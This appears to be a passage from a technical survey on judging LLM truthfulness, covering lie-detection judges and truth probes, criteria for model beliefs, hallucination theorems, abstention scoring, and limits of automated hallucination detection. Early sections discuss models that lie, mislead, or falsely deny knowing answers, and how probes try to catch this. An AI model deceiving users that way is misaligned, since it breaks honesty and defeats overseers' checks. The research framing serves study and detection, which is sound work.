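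EleutherAI then tested whether a judge could detect a lie from a reply that carries no information. It took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same statement that the model didn't know the answer. Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a small Qwen model could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Since models tend to answer the same questions correctly, a high score for a judge is weak evidence that it has detected anything specific to the model being judged.

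Probes can respond to something other than belief too. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested truth probes on lies and on statements that mislead without being false. For example, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats might reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When statements were presented alone, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 84% of lies and 54% of misleading statements. Including the question raised the figure for misleading statements to 74%.

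Berger counts this rise as an improvement because the aim was to catch deception, but for a reality-alignment score these flags are false alarms. When the question was included, the probe for Mistral 7B even flagged misleading statements more often than lies (82% against 65%). That probe was right on only 61% of ordinary test statements, but the result suggests that it was partly detecting odd answers.

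### What would make an internal state a belief?

Whether the trained models lie depends on what counts as a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural test, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. By that test, a gender model that always denies knowing the user's gender is sincere. Other theories define belief by how a system tends to act, or by which beliefs make best sense of its behaviour. Under those theories, the feminine endings in the model's translations would also count as evidence of what it believes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, within certain versions of these two kinds of theory, every viable theory attributes beliefs to language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act.

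Researchers use probes to look for belief inside the model instead. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Depending on the layer, the probe correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of their negations. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to between 53% and 60%. These probes may have missed information that was in the model, since the non-linear probe that Haller and colleagues retrained did handle negation.

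They also tested a method that needs no labels, *contrast-consistent search*. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. If these are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimises the average of

loss = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

A probe that gives 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with it has a loss of only 0.0009, even though its scores don't depend on whether the sentence is true. At the last layer, the trained probes did almost exactly this and were right 55% of the time.

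Levinstein and Herrmann see a problem that would remain even if more training data fixed these failures. Researchers can label only settled claims, and among those, nearly every true claim also has properties such as being "true and commonly believed". A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth. Even an accurate probe might not detect the model's beliefs. They compare it to someone who makes excellent forecasts of share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. Those forecasts aren't what the uncle believes.

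Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. They disagree with sceptics who argue that a system that only predicts the next word can't have any. An investor may care only about profit, they reply, but still needs accurate beliefs to make a profit, and tracking the truth could help a model predict text in the same way. Whether models do this is largely an empirical question.

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), sets out four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like.

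| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know | Settled facts, such as which country a city is in |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together and survive rewording | Compare a statement with its negation |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Train a probe on cities and test it on medicine |
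| Use | The model relies on it when deciding what to write | Alter it and see whether the answers get worse |

Each condition is a matter of degree. Accuracy allows for false beliefs because it applies only to things the model should know. Someone learning a stranger's language has to assume the stranger is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy.

### Do probes meet enough of the conditions?

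The best recent case that they do comes from Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on 12 models to classify statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither. They then tested whether each belief survived when combined with other statements that the model didn't reject:

stability of a belief = share of those statements given which its probability stays above the threshold for belief

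If "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold given 88 of 100 such statements, its stability is 0.88. The probabilities were rarely perfectly coherent, but usually needed only small adjustments to become so, with medians between 0.015 and 0.062 across the three subjects. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more on average when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities.

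This is evidence of coherence and, to some extent, of use. But Dies and colleagues trained the probe for combined statements on labels derived from a logic of conditionals, so some of the coherence may come from the training. Predicting behaviour is also weaker evidence of use than showing that the answer changes when the representation is altered. The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, which could reflect the statements or the probing method instead of each model's own beliefs.

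The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Probes often transfer poorly between datasets, but in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements still separated true statements from false ones in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. The paper notes that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Probes can meet the accuracy condition and come close to meeting the coherence condition, but it remains doubtful whether they meet the uniformity and use conditions.

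### A perfect belief reader

Even a probe that met all four conditions perfectly would miss every sincere error. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 85 are true and sincere, 10 are sincere errors and 5 are lies. The probe flags only the 5 lies, so its AUROC for detecting lies is 1.0. Its AUROC for detecting false claims is only 0.67, because it scores the 10 sincere errors the same as the true claims.

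The belief reader could also flag a true claim. If a model believes that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and tries to mislead someone by naming Jon Fosse, the actual winner, the belief reader would mark that answer as a lie.

Herrmann and Levinstein hope that a reliable way of reading a model's beliefs could eventually help find subjects on which the model is consistently mistaken. Someone would still have to compare those beliefs with the facts.

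## What can be proved about detecting errors

A proof can cover every model or detector that meets its assumptions, while an experiment tests only particular ones, though those assumptions may be unrealistic. Two recent proofs are relevant to reality-alignment scores. One links the errors a model writes to the errors it would make when judging whether a statement is valid. The other gives conditions under which a detector can eventually tell whether a model ever produces false statements.

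### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The first result concerns *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not yet adjusted to act as assistants. It appears in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) restate and extend it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

In a hypothetical test, a model must say whether each statement is valid. Half the statements come from the same source as the model's training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, and half are random plausible falsehoods. A base model can take this test without further training by classifying a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. The theorem is that the model writes false statements at least about twice as often as it makes mistakes on this test.

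In symbols, let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones, and set the threshold at 1/*E*. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (mistake rate on the test) − *V*/*E* − δ

The term *V*/*E* is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures a weak kind of miscalibration. If *A* is the set of statements above the threshold, *q*(*A*) the chance that the model writes one of them, and *p*(*A*) their share of the source text, then

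δ = |*q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|

The proof looks at the two sides of the threshold separately:

- **Above it**, the only mistakes are false statements that pass as valid. Each makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice as much.
- **At or below it**, the only mistakes are valid statements that count as errors. Twice their share of the test equals the share of the source text below the threshold. The model puts the same total probability there, give or take δ. Valid statements can take up at most *V*/*E* of that probability, since there are *V* of them with at most 1/*E* each. The rest must go to false statements.

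Adding the two sides gives the inequality.

### Guessing and abstaining

Suppose users ask for each of 100 people's birthdays equally often. A model has learned 80 of the dates and has no information about the other 20. The source text always gives the correct date, and "I don't know" also counts as valid, so each question has two valid answers and 364 false ones. The table compares a model that spreads its guesses evenly over the year with one that abstains.

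| | Guesses the other 20 | Abstains on the other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × mistake rate on the test | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Valid answers / false answers | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| δ | 0 | 0.200 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 0.195 | below 0 |
| Actual error rate | 0.199 | 0 |

Both models fail the test on the same 20 dates. The second avoids generating errors because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the source text does, which makes δ large. The theorem therefore allows a model that never hallucinates, but such a model can't also match the source text. OpenAI gives the example of a system that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

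Training a base model pushes δ towards zero. The usual training loss penalises low probabilities for the text that actually occurs. If we multiply the probabilities of all statements in *A* by 1 + α and rescale so that everything adds up to 1, the loss becomes

loss(α) = loss(0) + ln(1 + α*q*(*A*)) − *p*(*A*) ln(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of the loss is *q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*). If the slope isn't zero, a small change in α would lower the loss, so training isn't complete. Later training as an assistant can have other goals, so the argument no longer applies.

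A model that only repeats its training text also avoids errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from a lecture by Adam Kalai, gives δ as zero for such a model, but this assumes the training data contains every valid statement. With a finite sample, the model assigns no probability to the valid statements it hasn't seen, and δ equals their share of the source text.

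*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the theorem as showing that hallucination arises from the statistical impossibility of perfect learning. That description leaves out abstention. Imperfect learning explains why a model lacks an answer, but the model hallucinates only if it answers anyway.

The theorem also gives little information about confident errors. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong candidates for the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and a model gives Murakami a probability of 97% and Fosse, the actual winner, 3%. Both names are above the threshold, so the model's only mistake on the test is accepting Murakami, one of the 1,000 wrong names. Its δ and the lower bound on its error rate are both zero, although its true error rate is 97%. Training on enough accurate text would correct this model, but real training text contains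 errors. OpenAI lists copying these errors as another cause of hallucination but leaves it out of the formal analysis.

### Facts that appear only once

The best-known consequence concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. If 100 people's birthdays appear eight times each and another 200 people's appear once each, the singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

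This rate estimates how often a new question will be about someone the model has never seen. When we remove one of the 1,000 examples at random, the person it describes is missing from the remaining data only if they appeared just once, which happens 20% of the time. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate.

For someone missing from the data, nothing the model learned depends on the right date. The proof can therefore treat that date as if someone picked it at random after training had finished. No model can then do better than chance on that part of the test, and the inequality turns this failure into errors in writing. With a probability of at least 99%,

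error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *E* is the smallest number of false answers to any question and *N* is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once. The correction terms lower this figure, especially for small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million, and there is no guarantee for 10,000. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher for large datasets.

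The model in that second proof memorises every date it has seen, including those it saw only once, and makes all its errors on people it has never seen. So the people who appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, and a list of them would be a poor guide to which claims to distrust.

Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the link between singletons and hallucinations, but the link doesn't explain every error. Models often invent academic references, even though real ones usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how models store such facts. A model can also be badly suited to a task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, perhaps because it processes chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its reasoning and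 counted one D.

### Why tests reward guessing

If abstaining prevents these errors, developers could train models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do so, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score an abstention lower than a useful answer with factual errors.

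They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
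|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The net score of AA-Omniscience corresponds to the row for 0.5.

Telling models whether to guess can change which one scores higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it abstained less often. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, with 21.8% against 20.2% for o4-mini.

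Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four models from late 2025 or earlier. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. The table shows the average score when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
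|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check raised every model's score whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check useful. Kalai and colleagues emphasise that with stated rules the check helps at every penalty, including zero. But at zero they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

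### Do models follow the stated rule?

The four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the check. A model that answers only when it is more than 75% likely to be right should score above zero at the 0.75 threshold. These models were overconfident, so a better rule alone can't make up for their poor estimates of confidence.

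Smaller models may respond to the option of abstaining but not to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.75, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase in the threshold slightly lowered the rate.

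To rule out poor self-knowledge as the only cause, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to submit it. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some cases. Moon corrected each model's P(True) using checked answers and submitted an answer only if the result was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat asking the model to abstain. But when the checked answers came from a different set of questions than the test, it did worse at 0.75. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to adapt to the stated threshold directly. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

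### Detection in the limit

The theorem from OpenAI and Georgia Tech uses the model's own probabilities to judge outputs. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask what any detector could achieve with unlimited time and computing power.

They build on a problem that E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, *identification in the limit*. A "language" here is a set of statements, which we can think of as everything true in one possible world. The learner knows the list of possible worlds but not which one is real. An adversary shows it the true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats, as long as each appears eventually. After each statement, the learner names a world. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point.

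Karbasi and colleagues add a language model that can produce a certain set of statements. The detector can check whether the model can produce a given statement, and whether that statement is true in a given possible world. After each example, the detector outputs whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model can produce at least one statement that is false in the real world. The detector succeeds if its answers are all correct from some point on.

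Their first theorem is that this kind of detection is possible for exactly the same collections of worlds as identification. One direction is straightforward, because a detector that has identified the real world can search the model's statements for one that is false there.

For the other direction, suppose a detector always succeeds. At each step, a procedure crosses off any possible world examined so far that lacks a statement the adversary has shown. It then treats each remaining world as if it were a language model and uses the detector to check whether it hallucinates. The examples never rule out a world that contains everything true plus some falsehoods, but the detector eventually rejects it. Eventually, the first world left on the list is the real one.

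### Why true statements may not be enough

A toy example shows how detection can fail. Suppose the only statements are "Episode 1 exists", "Episode 2 exists" and so on, all about one television series. In one possible world the series never ends, and in every other world it ended after some number of episodes. A language model that outputs every one of these statements hallucinates in every world except the one where the series never ends.

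The adversary can defeat any detector as follows:

1. Show "Episode 1 exists" over and over. If this went on forever, the series would have one episode, so a successful detector must eventually say that the model hallucinates.
2. As soon as it does, switch to "Episode 2 exists". By the same reasoning, the detector must again say at some point that the model hallucinates.
3. Continue with episode 3, episode 4 and so on.

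If the detector ever stops giving that verdict, the adversary stays on the current episode, and the detector is wrong about a finite series. Otherwise, the adversary shows every episode, so the series is endless and the model is right about everything, yet the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times.

Inspecting the model's hidden states wouldn't show whether it hallucinates here, because they could be identical whether the series ended after episode 20 or never ended, and only the facts about the series determine whether it hallucinates. But a real model's training text comes from the world it describes, so its hidden states can carry information about that world.

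Detection becomes easy if the endless world is removed from the list. The detector assumes that the highest episode shown so far is the last, and it is right once the true last episode has appeared. Whether detection is possible depends on a condition that Dana Angluin proved in 1980. Each world must have a finite set of true statements, called a *tell-tale*, that no strictly smaller world on the list contains in full. A series of 20 episodes has the tell-tale "Episode 20 exists". The endless series has none, because any finite set of its episodes also fits a series that ended.

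Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each world contains the multiples of one number, and mistakenly state that detection is impossible there. Angluin's condition holds in this example because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the world. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem. Their claim that detection fails for "most" collections is informal and means that few collections of interest meet the condition.

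### What labelled false statements change

In the second theorem, the adversary shows every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection then works for every collection of worlds that can be put in a numbered list. The detector only has to check whether the model can produce any statement labelled false so far. If it can, the detector reports that the model hallucinates. Otherwise, the detector reports that it doesn't.

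If the model never produces a falsehood, the detector never reports an error. If the model can produce one, that statement eventually appears with its label, and every later verdict is right. In the television example, if the series ended after episode 20, the detector correctly reports an error once it receives "Episode 21 exists" labelled false.

A verdict that the model hallucinates is therefore final, but a verdict that it doesn't could change with the next label. The method keeps a growing list of known errors without learning anything general about falsehood, and it works only because the list eventually includes every false statement.

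Karbasi and colleagues take the result as support for training with human feedback, and they cite Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which learned from labelled true and false statements. The theorem shows that false examples can supply information that true ones lack, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a limited set of labels will judge new claims correctly. Many supervised probes transfer poorly, which is consistent with this limitation. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

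### A guarantee and an average

A detector can fail in the limit and still be right nearly always. In the television example, a detector that always flags the model as hallucinating is right in every world except the endless one, so its average accuracy would be high if endless series were rare. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out detectors with high AUROC scores, which measure performance on particular questions.

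The positive result is also weaker than it may sound. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) points out that success in the limit allows the number of examples needed to depend on the target and on the order of the examples. An adversary could repeat "Episode 1 exists" a billion times before showing anything else, so no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to be enough. A statistical guarantee would usually give such a number for a chosen level of accuracy.

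The yes-or-no verdict is also of limited use for current models because almost all of them produce some false statements. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, but they don't solve that problem. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) loosens the standard in a related way for models that write statements rather than detect errors. It allows infinitely many errors as long as their share of the output falls to zero, as it would if a model erred only on its 10th, 100th and 1,000th statements and so on. Under this standard, algorithms can handle some collections that no algorithm can handle with a finite number of errors.

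The two theories seem to disagree about whether writing is harder than judging because they set the writer different tasks. In the limit framework, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that an algorithm can eventually write only new, true statements for any numbered list of infinite languages, including many for which detection is impossible. The inequality from OpenAI and Georgia Tech implies that writing is at least as hard as judging. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can keep to a narrow range of safe statements, while a base model has to reproduce the whole range of its training text, including facts it has had no chance to learn.
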